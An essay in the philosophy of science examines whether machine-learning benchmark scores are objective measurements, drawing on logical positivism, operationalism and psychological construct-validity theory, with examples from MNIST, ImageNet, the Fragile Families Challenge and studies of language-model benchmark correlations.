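# Objective Measurement in Machine Learning Evaluation: The Positivist Ideal and Its Critics

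## What the positivist ideal claims and what a benchmark is

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that deals with programs that learn a skill from examples, unlike older programs, which follow rules someone wrote out in full. Researchers compare their methods mainly by benchmarks, which are shared tests made up of a task, a dataset, a scoring rule and usually a public ranking. In most papers, a new method counts as an advance if it scores higher than its predecessors.

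Researchers often treat benchmark scores as objective measurements. The idea of objective measurement has a long history in philosophy, and people usually associate it with logical positivism (also called logical empiricism), a movement of the 1920s to 1950s whose members tied the meaning of scientific statements to observation and logic. Philosophers have since criticised the idea on many grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* reports that fifty years of close attention to scientific practice have made several versions of the ideal look either questionable or unattainable. Whether these criticisms apply to benchmarks depends on what exactly the ideal claims and how benchmark scores are produced.

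### A benchmark, part by part

MNIST (Modified National Institute of Standards and Technology), which Yann LeCun and colleagues published in 1998, is one of the simplest benchmarks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) uses it to illustrate the four parts of a benchmark.

The first part is the task, which is to name the handwritten digit, from 0 to 9, in a small grey picture. The second is the dataset, a collection of such pictures, each with a label giving the answer that counts as correct. Researchers call these labels the ground truth. Developers use some of the pictures, the training set, to build their system and keep the rest, the held-out test set, for scoring only. Without that separation, a system could score perfectly by storing every picture with its label, yet fail on new digits.

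The third part is the metric, the rule that turns a system's answers into a number. For MNIST the metric is accuracy, the share of test pictures the system names correctly. The fourth is a public leaderboard that ranks systems by that number. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the best current methods reach about 99.87%, and researchers now regard MNIST as too easy and essentially solved.

The same scheme covers much harder benchmarks, and a little notation shows why. Write $f$ for the system, $x_i$ for the $i$-th test picture, $y_i$ for its label and $n$ for the number of test pictures. The metric assigns a penalty $\ell$ to each answer, which for MNIST is 0 if the answer matches the label and 1 if it does not. The score is the average penalty:

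$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Statisticians call this the empirical error. A system with 99.87% accuracy has an empirical error of 0.0013.

Researchers mainly want to know the expected error, $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$, which is the average penalty over all the pictures that the same source could supply, rather than the error on those particular pictures. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify the step from the empirical error to the expected one: the test data must be independent of the system, so that nobody has trained on them; the test pictures must be independent draws from one fixed distribution; and there must be enough of them. For example, if a system misreads 13 pictures out of 10,000, chance in the choice of pictures gives the measured error rate a standard error of about 0.04 percentage points, so a lead of two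 or three pictures is weak evidence that one system reads better than another. Researchers can relax each condition, though doing so sometimes widens the margin of error.

All of this supports a conclusion about more pictures of the same kind, but not yet one about reading handwriting in general, still less about vision. *Are We Learning Yet?*, a 2021 review of evaluation failures by Liao, Taori and colleagues, distinguishes a "learning problem" from a "task". A dataset and a metric completely define a learning problem. A task is something people state in words, such as image classification, and it need not have a single correct definition. MNIST is one learning problem that stands in for image classification, and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, is another. In these terms, a benchmark is a learning problem that researchers treat as a sign of progress on some wider task.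 Computing a score is a separate step from treating it as evidence of that progress.

Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a benchmark is best understood as a measuring instrument, and they compare it to an intelligence test. The system takes the test, the pictures are the questions, and the examiner infers something from the total score. The comparison matters because benchmarks are now used well beyond the engineering projects for which the American defence research agency DARPA made them standard in the late 1980s. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis received a Nobel Prize in 2024 for models that predict protein structures, and those models had far outperformed all earlier methods on CASP, a prediction contest that dates from 1994. If benchmarks are measuring instruments, the questions philosophers have asked about thermometers and measuring rods also apply to them.

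### Objective results and objective procedures

The same 2021 review states the view at issue plainly. Liao and colleagues write that benchmarks come with "a clearly defined performance metric that enables objective assessments of different ...". In the next sentence they warn that one number for a whole algorithm creates an "illusion of simplicity", since it leaves out the assumptions built into the test. They are critics of benchmarking who sort through complaints from 107 survey papers, yet they still grant that the metric makes the comparison objective.

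One sentence from one paper cannot show how many researchers would put it that way. How they use scores is probably better evidence. Liao and colleagues observe that in most empirical papers, researchers decide whether a new method has merit by scoring it on a held-out test set and comparing the result with prior work. Freiesleben and Zezulka, borrowing a phrase from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, call this the "iron rule" of machine learning, meaning that a new algorithm is justified largely by beating the best existing score. Researchers who judge methods this way are relying on the scores to be objective, even if they don't use the word.

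"Objective" has more than one sense, and two are easily confused here. In the first, a result is objective if it is true to the facts. On this view, there are facts in the world, and science does well to the degree that it discovers them and leaves out the scientist's own perspective. In the second sense, a procedure is objective if it is free of personal bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Eiffel Tower's height. The statement that the tower is 324 metres tall relies on assumptions, including a standard unit and conventions about the use of instruments, but it does not depend on who does the measuring.

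A scoring procedure can be free of personal bias and still give a wrong result. Suppose a picture in the MNIST test set that is plainly a 7 was labeled "1". If a system answers "7", every laboratory that runs the scoring program will mark the answer wrong, and all of them will agree on a total that misstates how well the system reads. Conversely, an experienced postal clerk who looks through a few hundred of the system's answers and judges it reliable may be right, even though the clerk followed no rule and a colleague might have judged differently.

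Liao and colleagues call an assessment objective because the metric is clearly defined, which describes the procedure. Readers of a leaderboard generally want to know about the result, namely which system is better. The positivist ideal, as it applies to benchmarks, is a set of claims that would connect the procedure to the result.

### Logical positivism and the five claims

The best-known group of logical positivists was the Vienna Circle, which met, often weekly, from 1924 to 1936 under the philosopher Moritz Schlick. Its members included the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, the social scientist Otto Neurath, the mathematician Hans Hahn and the physicist Philipp Frank. Hans Reichenbach led an allied society in Berlin, and Carl Hempel visited Vienna from there. Karl Popper, whom later writers often group with the positivists, discussed the Circle's doctrines with some members but never joined.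 Fascism and Schlick's murder in 1936 scattered the group, and several of the emigrants later shaped the philosophy of science in the United States.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vienna Circle* (2006), the Circle's members agreed on fairly little. They held that the truths of logic and mathematics state no facts about the world, and that any other statement has cognitive meaning only if experience could test it in some sense. They rejected metaphysics on that basis. Beyond this they disagreed, often sharply, and changed their minds on central points within a few years.

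The "positivist" ideal of objective measurement is more specific than that common ground. It consists of five claims, each with a counterpart in how people read an MNIST score.

1. The meaning claim: a scientific concept means the operations by which scientists measure it. On this view "ability to read handwritten digits" means doing well on a test such as MNIST, and there is no further fact about reading for the score to miss.
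2. The neutrality claim: people can read off a measurement without relying on contested theory. Two researchers who disagree about everything in the science of vision can still check whether the system's "7" matches the label "7", and they will count the same number of matches.
3. The value claim: moral, political and commercial values play no part in accepting a result. A system that names 9,987 of 10,000 digits correctly ranks above one that names 9,950, whoever built it and whatever they plan to do with it.
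4. The rule claim: a fixed procedure gives the same number whoever follows it. A first-year student and the head of a laboratory who run the same scoring program on the same answers get the same accuracy.
5. The independence claim: the number reports a property that exists whether or not anyone measures it, and that measuring leaves unchanged. The system had its error rate on digits of this kind before anybody scored it, and it has the same one afterwards.

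The rule claim is about procedures, and the independence claim is about results. The neutrality and value claims are meant to support the inference from the first to the second, because if neither disputed theory nor anybody's interests can affect the score, fewer things can make it inaccurate. The meaning claim supports the inference more directly, since a test that defines an ability cannot mismeasure it.

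### Who held which claim

The meaning claim comes from Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who worked outside the Vienna Circle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Bridgman produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him. Every existing gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to work out what it meant to say how high the pressure was. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), he generalised this into the claim that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". His main example was length, which a surveyor measures by laying a rod end to end and an astronomer by timing a beam of light. Bridgman thought that, strictly speaking, the two are measuring different things that ought to have different names. He allowed one name for both as a convenience, so long as the two methods agreed wherever both applied.

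This sentence gave rise to operationalism, a doctrine Bridgman came to dislike. He said he abhorred the word because it suggested a dogma, and in 1938 he conceded that his formula was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". The positivists were enthusiastic at first, and one of them, Herbert Feigl, travelled to Harvard in 1930 to learn from Bridgman. Their enthusiasm turned to disappointment once philosophers tried to build a theory of meaning on his remarks.

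Carnap had started from a related position. In 1928 he believed that one could translate every sentence of science into sentences about perceptions. Carnap (1936) rejected this view in *Testability and Meaning*, using the word "soluble" as an example. Suppose we define "x is soluble in water" as "whenever x is put into water, x dissolves". A wooden match that burnt up yesterday without ever touching water logically meets this definition, because there was no occasion on which it was put into water and failed to dissolve. The definition therefore wrongly counts the match as soluble.

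Carnap's repair was a weaker kind of sentence, which he called a reduction sentence. With $W(x,t)$ for "x is put into water at time t", $D(x,t)$ for "x dissolves at time t" and $S(x)$ for "x is soluble", it runs:

$$W(x,t) \rightarrow \big(S(x) \leftrightarrow D(x,t)\big)$$

In words, if x is put into water at time t, then x is soluble if and only if it dissolves. This defines "soluble" for things that are put into water and leaves it undefined for everything else. Further laws can narrow the gap. For example, if two bodies of the same substance are either both soluble or both insoluble, then the match is insoluble, because other pieces of wood do not dissolve. But some gap may always remain, and nobody can fully replace "soluble" with terms for what we observe. Observation still gives the term part of its meaning, but not all of it. Much the same applies to benchmarks, because "reads digits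 correctly" also describes what something would do under certain conditions. If it meant "names every digit correctly whenever shown one", then a program that its developers deleted before its first run would count as reading digits correctly, because it was never shown one.

Neurath attacked the neutrality claim. The Circle's members called the basic records of observation from which science was supposed to start "protocol sentences", and Carnap had at first described them as needing no verification. In *Protocol Sentences*, Neurath (1932) replied with the example of a scholar called Kalon who can write with both hands at once. With the left hand Kalon records seeing nothing in the room but a table, and with the right, for the same moment, nothing but a bird. Science cannot keep both records, so it has to discard at least one, and Neurath saw no reason why it should not also discard a report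 that clashes with a large body of established laws. He held that any sentence can be revised, and compared scientists to sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea and can never put it into dry dock to start again from the best materials. If Neurath is right, an entry in the MNIST answer key is open to revision too. The encyclopedia's entry on objectivity names Carnap and Popper among the prominent defenders of the weaker idea that observations can at least in principle decide between rival theories.

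The best-known source of the value claim is Reichenbach's 1938 distinction between how a scientist arrives at a theory and how evidence justifies it. On the usual reading, a researcher's politics or funders may explain where an idea came from but have no bearing on whether to accept it. Nearly all philosophers agree that interests influence which problems scientists take up and how others use the results, so building a digit benchmark because banks wanted to process cheques would not violate the claim. The dispute concerns the stages in between, where scientists gather evidence and accept or reject a hypothesis. Even there, the claim allows values such as accuracy and simplicity, as signs that a theory may be true. The positivists themselves disagreed about the role of values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some members of the Circle thought social and political considerations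 may legitimately help to decide between theories when the evidence leaves the choice open.

The rule claim is harder to attribute to anyone in the Vienna Circle. The psychologist S. S. Stevens, who promoted operationalism, came close to it when he defined measurement as the "assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules". The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison call the wider attitude mechanical objectivity, in which scientists follow a routine to keep out personal judgement. Carnap, for one, wrote in 1936 that whether the observations suffice for accepting a statement is a practical decision, and that "There is no general rule to determine our decision." But he called the observations themselves the objective component, and thought that in simple cases they are so overwhelming that the element of decision practically vanishes. On MNIST, the scoring program calculates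 99.87% by rule, but that rule doesn't determine whether the score is high enough to accept that the system can read digits.

The independence claim belongs to a different tradition, realism about measurement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, realists hold that measurement estimates properties or relations that do not depend on the beliefs, conventions or methods of the people who measure. On this view, a solid rod's length has a definite ratio to the standard metre whether or not anyone measures it. Realists developed this position largely in opposition to the strong forms of operationalism and conventionalism that dominated the subject from the 1930s to the 1960s, so "positivist" is an odd label for it. Reichenbach made a conventionalist argument that no experiment could show that a measuring rod keeps its length when moved, since an undetectable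 force might stretch or shrink everything alike. He concluded that "the rod keeps its length" is a convention, neither true nor false.

Still, the related idea that science is objective when it is faithful to the facts recurs in Carnap, Hempel, Popper and Reichenbach, though few philosophers have endorsed it without reservation. The five-part positivist ideal is therefore a composite. Parts of it recur in the work of all these writers, but it would be unfair to attribute the whole to any of them. Hempel, for example, objected that operationalism would break science up into an endless number of separate concepts.

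The five claims are still worth examining, because anyone who reads a leaderboard as a plain report of which system is better relies on several of them, usually without saying so. One question is whether the claims are consistent with each other, since the first makes an ability depend on its test and the last makes it independent of any test. Another is whether the way researchers build, run and use benchmarks satisfies them.

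## Defining an ability by the test that measures it

The meaning claim and the independence claim are hard to reconcile, because a test might mismeasure an ability that exists whether or not anyone tests for it, but cannot mismeasure one that it defines. Someone who reads a leaderboard as a report on what systems can do has to give up one of these claims or weaken both. Bridgman had a serious reason for wanting the meaning claim, though it may look like the obvious one to drop.

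### Why Bridgman tied concepts to operations

Bridgman took his lesson from Albert Einstein's work on simultaneity. Earlier physicists had assumed that whether two distant events happen at the same time depends only on the events. Einstein looked at how an observer would find out. The procedure involves the observer as well as the events, so observers moving at different speeds can get different answers. In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) argued that physicists could have left room for this discovery if they had paid attention to their own procedures, and he wanted to make another such shock impossible.

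Bridgman's method was to give a concept only the content that some procedure supplies. Newton had written of an absolute time that flows evenly whatever else happens. But every way of telling the time compares one process with another, so no procedure measures absolute time. Bridgman concluded that the phrase "absolute time" is meaningless, where others would have said that absolute time does not exist. He thought later experience could never contradict a concept built only from procedures, because such a concept would never have gone beyond experience.

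This security requires a great deal of detail. Bridgman noted that a complete description of a surveyor measuring with a rod would include the rod's temperature, any magnetism, and the path and speed at which the surveyor moves it. People leave most of this out because it has never made a difference, but a more accurate experiment might show that it does. He also asked whether, to measure a moving street car, we should run and jump on from behind with the measuring stick or let the car pick us up from in front, and answered that only an experiment could show whether it matters.

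The idea had its largest effect in psychology. Edwin Boring had already called a 1923 article "Intelligence as the Tests Test It". Edward Tolman, who studied how rats solve problems, treated hunger as the time since an animal last ate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he needed something he could control in an experiment, but he did not deny that hunger is a feeling. Benchmark developers are in a similar position. They can't directly observe a program's ability to classify images, so they run it on a fixed set of pictures and count how many it classifies correctly.

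### A measure that cannot be wrong

The philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out that on a strict reading, where a procedure defines a concept and the concept has no further meaning, there is no point in asking whether the procedure is valid, because it is valid by convention. In the earlier example of an imagined MNIST picture of a 7 with the label "1", if reading digits just means agreeing with the labels, a system that answers "7" has misread the digit. Anyone who calls the label a mistake is already using a wider idea of reading than agreement with the labels.

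Hempel's complaint about an endless supply of concepts was also about how sciences improve. He held that as scientists discover more laws, they link their concepts more closely, and that these links often give them reason to change the procedure that first defined a concept. We would normally call such a change better measurement, but under Bridgman's strict rule it creates a new concept. Correcting that one label in MNIST would specify a new set of operations, so nobody could say that the corrected test measures digit reading better than the old one.

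Bridgman was less strict in practice. He accepted concepts such as the stress inside a solid body, which no instrument can measure directly, as long as the theory that used them was connected to some measurement. He also came to count calculations and other mental acts as operations. The physicist Henry Margenau thought the doctrine became trivial if pencil-and-paper work counted as an operation, because almost any concept would then pass. But he also thought that counting only laboratory procedures would rule out too much of physics.

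Some of operationalism may still be worth keeping. Hasok Chang, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry on it, describes how Josiah Wedgwood, an eighteenth-century potter whose kilns were too hot for any thermometer, built a temperature scale based on how much clay shrinks at great heat. His scale began above the point where mercury boils, so it did not overlap with the Fahrenheit scale. A strict operationalist would have treated the two scales as measuring separate concepts. Yet everyone wanted a conversion, including Wedgwood, who produced one that put his air furnace at 21,877°F. The chemist John Frederic Daniell later objected that Wedgwood's figure for the melting point of silver could not be right, because chemists who had ruined silver crucibles knew that silver melts very soon after it reaches a bright red heat.

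Without a better thermometer, Daniell corrected the instrument using what people knew about fires, fuel and melting metal. Chang concludes that operations give concepts meaning, but that measuring is only one such operation. He recasts Bridgman's doctrine as a caution against extending a concept to new situations without procedures to support its use there. That is sensible advice for anyone who applies a word like "reasoning", which has a settled use for people, to a computer program.

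The philosopher Brian Ellis loosened the doctrine in another way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*, he allowed that different procedures could measure the same quantity, provided they always put the same objects in the same order. This criterion suits benchmarks fairly well, since researchers use them mostly to rank systems. But two procedures can produce the same order for unrelated reasons. Among children aged four to fourteen, a tape measure and a vocabulary test would produce much the same ranking, because older children are taller and know more words.

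### Two readings of an ImageNet score

When Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set by following the original procedure, systems scored about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures. Researchers looked for the cause of the drop, which makes sense only if both tests are supposed to measure the same ability. If "image classification" meant the score on the original ImageNet, the new score would measure something else, and the difference would need no explanation.

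If "image classification" instead means more than the score, there is a discrepancy to investigate, but anyone who cites the score as evidence of the ability has to show how the two are connected.

In practice people tend to combine the two readings. Raji, Bender and colleagues, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, observe that the field often treats benchmarks such as ImageNet as definitions of its essential tasks, then uses the scores to support claims far beyond those tasks. They cite, among other examples, one ImageNet creator's description of it as an "attempt to map the entire world of objects". They also complain that curators often build "general" benchmarks from whatever data is easy to get, without a theory of the ability in question. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, finds the same habit in research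 on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Researchers often report a good result on a set of mathematics problems as if it were mathematical ability itself. The score then seems beyond dispute because it defines the ability, and important because the ability is much wider than the test, but no single meaning of "mathematical ability" supports both claims.

One narrow quantity, a system's expected error over all the pictures that MNIST's source could supply, fits both the meaning claim and the independence claim. The source and the metric define it completely, which should satisfy an operationalist. The system also has this expected error before anybody scores it, and a score on 10,000 pictures can miss it by chance. So a measurement can be wrong about a concept that a procedure defines, if the definition refers to unlimited repetition of the procedure. But it can be wrong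 only by chance. If the source keeps supplying sevens with the label "1", those labels are part of the definition however long the testing goes on. Someone who wants to make claims about reading, image classification or reasoning has to drop the meaning claim and show how the score is connected to that ability.

### Connecting a score to an ability

Psychologists faced this problem in the early 1950s, when a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what researchers should investigate before a test is published. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) reports that the committee distinguished four types of validity. Construct validity, the subject of the paper, has been the most influential. It is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a test score as a measure of a construct, an attribute such as reasoning ability that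 people can't observe directly and instead infer from test results.

Cronbach and Meehl's answer was the nomological network, a network of laws. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, traces it to the logical empiricists' later view of theories, especially Hempel's picture of concepts as knots and laws as the threads between them. A construct gets its meaning from its links to other constructs and to things people can observe. For instance, psychologists expect good reasoners to have good working memory, and they expect reasoning to have little to do with emotional intelligence. If scores on a new reasoning test rise with scores on memory tests and are unrelated to emotional intelligence scores, that supports both the test and the network. On this view, test results fix part of a concept's meaning but never all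 of it, which is a much weaker form of the meaning claim and close to Carnap's conclusion about "soluble".

Samuel Messick, in 1989, and later Michael Kane treated validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a test, rather than of the test itself. An arithmetic score may justify saying that a pupil can solve more sums of the same kind, but not putting the pupil in a lower class. On Kane's argument-based account, whoever interprets a score must list the steps from the score to the conclusion and the assumptions behind each step, then look for evidence for and against them. Freiesleben objects that this gives little help in working out what the construct is. Kane partly agrees, and accepts that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a network to support them.

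Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, thought that all this had become too complicated. On their causal account, a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A mercury thermometer is valid in this sense because warmth makes the mercury expand. The definition includes neither networks nor arguments, though researchers may need both to find out whether a test meets it. Of the three accounts, only this one keeps the independence claim in full.

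It is also the hardest to apply to a language model. Freiesleben doubts that it is clear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning, rather than just behave in ways that resemble human reasoning. Researchers who study the internal workings of models have traced mechanisms for fairly narrow things, such as facts about Paris or addition. These findings fall short of identifying a part of the model whose state is its reasoning ability.

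The accounts differ less in practice than this suggests. Suppose that a language model gets nearly full marks on a set of logic puzzles because the puzzles and their solutions were in its training data. Cronbach and Meehl would expect its score to be higher than its scores on other reasoning tests. Kane would reject the assumption that the model had not seen the puzzles. Borsboom would say that memory, not reasoning, caused the score. But a strict operationalist would have no objection, since the model did get the marks. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the causal and argument-based accounts as complementary, with the causal one explaining what validity is and the argument-based one how to establish it.

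### Five inferences from a score

Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt Kane's account to benchmarks and put it into a short formula:

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

Here $F$ is a set of systems, $M(F)$ is their measured scores, $A$ is a set of additional assumptions and $I$ is the desired conclusion. The scores and assumptions together should imply the conclusion. This requirement alone guarantees little, because anyone can choose assumptions strong enough to yield the conclusion they want. A researcher also needs evidence for $A$ that does not presuppose $I$, and should narrow $I$ when that evidence is insufficient. Freiesleben and Zezulka identify five recurring inferences and give conditions that would justify each.

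| Inference | What it concludes from the score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The system would do as well on further data from the same source | The test data are independent of the system, are independent draws from one distribution, and are numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It would do as well on other relevant benchmarks | Performance is robust across related problems and data sources; the score is informative about other metrics |
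| Conceptualization | It does as well on the task that people describe in words | The learning problem describes the task; the data represent the task's classes; the metric reflects success at the task |
| Predictability | The best score marks the limit of what any system could do | The systems are diverse enough and the dataset large enough; the data include the relevant features |
| Decision | People should act on the score by a certain rule | The rule reflects costs and benefits, is fair across groups, and has no harmful wider effects |

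The 99.87% on MNIST can illustrate all of these inferences. Generalization applies the score to more pictures from the same source. Extrapolation applies it to digits from elsewhere, perhaps from a country where people put a bar through their sevens. Conceptualization treats it as a measure of reading handwriting, which most people would take to include letters and digits that touch. A predictability inference would be that no system can read the last 0.13% of the pictures. A bank that lets the system read cheques without a clerk is making a decision inference. For the bank, a misread digit in the thousands place is a much bigger problem than one in the pence, but accuracy counts them the same.

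Each conclusion needs its own evidence, and that evidence can fail for any of them. In the ImageNet challenge, for example, a system could give five guesses per picture and was counted as correct if one of them matched the label. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" would earn full marks on a picture of a miniature schnauzer. This weakens the claim that the metric reflects success at classifying images, but not the generalization inference, because the system would presumably do as well by this metric on further pictures.

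### Are life outcomes unpredictable?

Low scores raise the same problem as high ones. The Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 sociology benchmark, drew on a survey of children born to unmarried parents in large American cities. Researchers had interviewed more than 4,200 families six times over fifteen years. Competitors had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, perseverance ("grit"), whether the household had suffered material hardship, and whether a parent had lost a job. They submitted 160 models, ranging from conventional statistics to machine learning.

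The metric compares a model's squared errors with those of someone who always guesses the average from the training data:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y}_{\text{train}})^2}$$

In this formula $y_i$ is the true outcome for family $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's prediction and $\bar{y}_{\text{train}}$ is the average outcome in the training data. A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for losing a job. Because the formula squares the errors, these scores make the models look slightly better than they are. For material hardship, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was about 12% smaller than the error from guessing the average. For losing a job, it was less than 2% smaller.

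It is tempting to conclude that life outcomes are unpredictable. But a model's score can only show that an outcome is at least so predictable. Write $X$ for everything the survey recorded about a family and $Y$ for the outcome. Apart from luck in a finite test set, no model that uses $X$ can score higher than

$$R^2_{\max}(X) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)$ is the variation that remains among families with identical survey answers. The best score in the contest is a floor under this ceiling, and a claim of unpredictability is about the ceiling. The ceiling also depends on $X$. If researchers record something further, $Z$, about each family, then $R^2_{\max}(X,Z)$ is at least as high as $R^2_{\max}(X)$ and may be much higher. The two conditions in the table for a predictability inference correspond to these two gaps. The models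 must come close to the ceiling, and the data must leave out nothing that would raise it.

The earlier steps of the argument hold up fairly well. The organisers scored the models on data they had not yet released, so nobody could have tuned a model to it. There is some doubt about who won, because when researchers resampled the test data, a different model came top for grades in more than half the samples. This hardly matters, though, since every model did badly. Other studies also found it hard to predict reoffending and long-term unemployment. But one study of people in their forties reached 0.53 on the same metric for the logarithm of hourly wages, and another predicted quite accurately which students would drop out. The survey also covers families who are poorer and less secure than most, at an age when lives change quickly, so its results may not apply to "life outcomes" in general.

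The inference that the outcomes were unpredictable is weaker. The models were diverse, but the survey contained 12,942 features for only 4,242 families, and the competitors could train on only some of those families. With so little data per feature, even a good method may miss a real pattern. Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the children and their families to find out what the data left out, concentrating on those whose grades the models had predicted badly. Some survey questions were too coarse, and some answers contained errors. Some relevant facts were missing, such as the strong support that one girl, who did better than predicted, had from people outside her immediate family. Other causes arose after the survey, so no questionnaire could have recorded them at the time. Only these later causes support the idea that the outcomes were unpredictable when the survey was done.

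Freiesleben and Zezulka draw the more limited conclusion that, with the kind of data researchers typically have, predictions of many life outcomes beat chance but are very likely to be poor, especially for young people in marginalised groups. This is still useful to a government considering whether to use such predictions. An operationalist who defined predictability as the best score in the contest could have drawn the stronger conclusion immediately, but it would have applied only to the contest, and Lundberg's interviews would have been irrelevant to it.

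### How often researchers check the connection

Few benchmarks come with this kind of argument. Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in 2025. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) reports that they documented weaknesses in construct validity and recommended better ways to develop benchmarks. Freiesleben cites the review as evidence that many benchmarks measure abilities other than the one they are meant to measure.

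Another way to check is to examine the scores. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks. Seventeen tested capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization), and the other 39 tested seven aspects of safety, such as bias, privacy and refusal of harmful requests. They kept 48 of the benchmarks, excluding four because the models' scores were too close together and another four because the rankings depended on how the models formatted their answers.

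Desai and colleagues used a method from a 1959 paper by the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske. Two tests of the same thing should rank people similarly (convergent validity), and tests of different things should agree less (discriminant validity). Desai's team grouped benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure and compared how the benchmarks ranked the 53 models.

When two safety benchmarks were meant to measure the same property, whether bias, refusal or the detection of unsafe content, the correlation between their rankings of models was often close to zero or even negative. Capability benchmarks did correlate with one another, but a reasoning benchmark often correlated with a knowledge benchmark about as strongly as with another reasoning benchmark.

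Desai and colleagues then repeated the comparison with individual questions, using a standard model from psychological testing. It gives each language model $m$ an ability $\theta_m$ and each question $i$ a difficulty $b_i$, and puts the probability of a correct answer at

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_m - b_i)}}$$

For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted this once with a single ability per language model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark, then measured how much better the separate abilities predicted held-back answers. They measured accuracy as the chance that the fit gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. The gain was 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks and only 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark, so the data gave no reason to treat reasoning and knowledge as separate abilities.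 The method can detect a difference where there is one, as the gain was 0.062 for a refusal benchmark and an over-refusal benchmark, which a model fails by turning down harmless requests.

The form of a test also mattered, sometimes more than its subject. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted agreement between two rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). The effect of a shared concept disappeared when Desai and colleagues distinguished benchmarks only by whether a language model graded the answers.

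Some benchmarks seem to measure the wrong thing. BBQ, for example, is meant to measure social bias. A typical question is who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The correct answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a new model.

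Safety benchmarks could agree weakly with one another even if all of them are well made. "Bias" may be a composite, like the Apgar score doctors use to rate newborns, which adds up five signs that need not correlate. It might also be several different concepts under one name, in which case Bridgman would have been right to ask for several names.

The strong agreement between reasoning and knowledge is ambiguous too. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability, which may raise a model's scores on everything. Kearns found that when researchers use standard statistical methods to extract underlying capabilities from benchmark scores, the result is often little more than a proxy for model size. The tape measure and the vocabulary test had the same problem. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size influences capabilities and capabilities influence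 scores, with some measurement error. It predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a rival method that does not account for the error.

### Do capability claims need a network of laws?

Freiesleben answers yes, at least for words such as "reasoning" and "theory of mind" (the ability to work out what others think). People told that a model can reason will expect of it roughly what they expect of a person who can reason. A benchmark supports that expectation only if its scores relate to other scores as the word's ordinary meaning implies. So researchers should draw up the network before they build the tests.

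For reasoning, Freiesleben suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account of human mental abilities. The theory puts narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning above them, and a general factor at the top. Researchers would build benchmarks for the narrow tasks, combine these into a reasoning score, and check whether that score is related to memory and other capabilities as the theory predicts. If a language model did extremely well on reasoning and very badly on working memory, which would be odd in people, the result would suggest that something is wrong with either the tests or the theory.

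A prediction of this kind depends on both the tests and the theory, so its failure does not show which is at fault. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because machine learning researchers have only begun to develop careful methods for designing them. The finding about answer formats supports this, since a network fitted to today's scores would partly reflect which tests share a format. But the theory may also be at fault, because it describes human minds, and nobody has shown that abilities are related in the same way in a language model.

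Borsboom and his colleagues raise a deeper objection, that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size", and that few if any terms in psychology have a network precise enough to identify them. Freiesleben replies that the shortage of data is a practical problem. Psychologists can give one person only so many tests, but a language model can take thousands. On whether correlations are enough in principle, Freiesleben claims only that the right pattern is necessary, because if reasoning has a real cause inside the model, that pattern should be among the cause's effects.

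Another difficulty is that if a construct's meaning is its place in a network, researchers who revise the network change the meaning, and those who use different networks are talking about different things. Freiesleben accepts this. It is a milder form of the multiplication of concepts that Hempel criticised in Bridgman's account, because one network can include many tests, so a new test no longer brings a new concept. But two laboratories with different theories of reasoning could each validate a benchmark without disagreeing about reasoning, because they would mean different things by the word.

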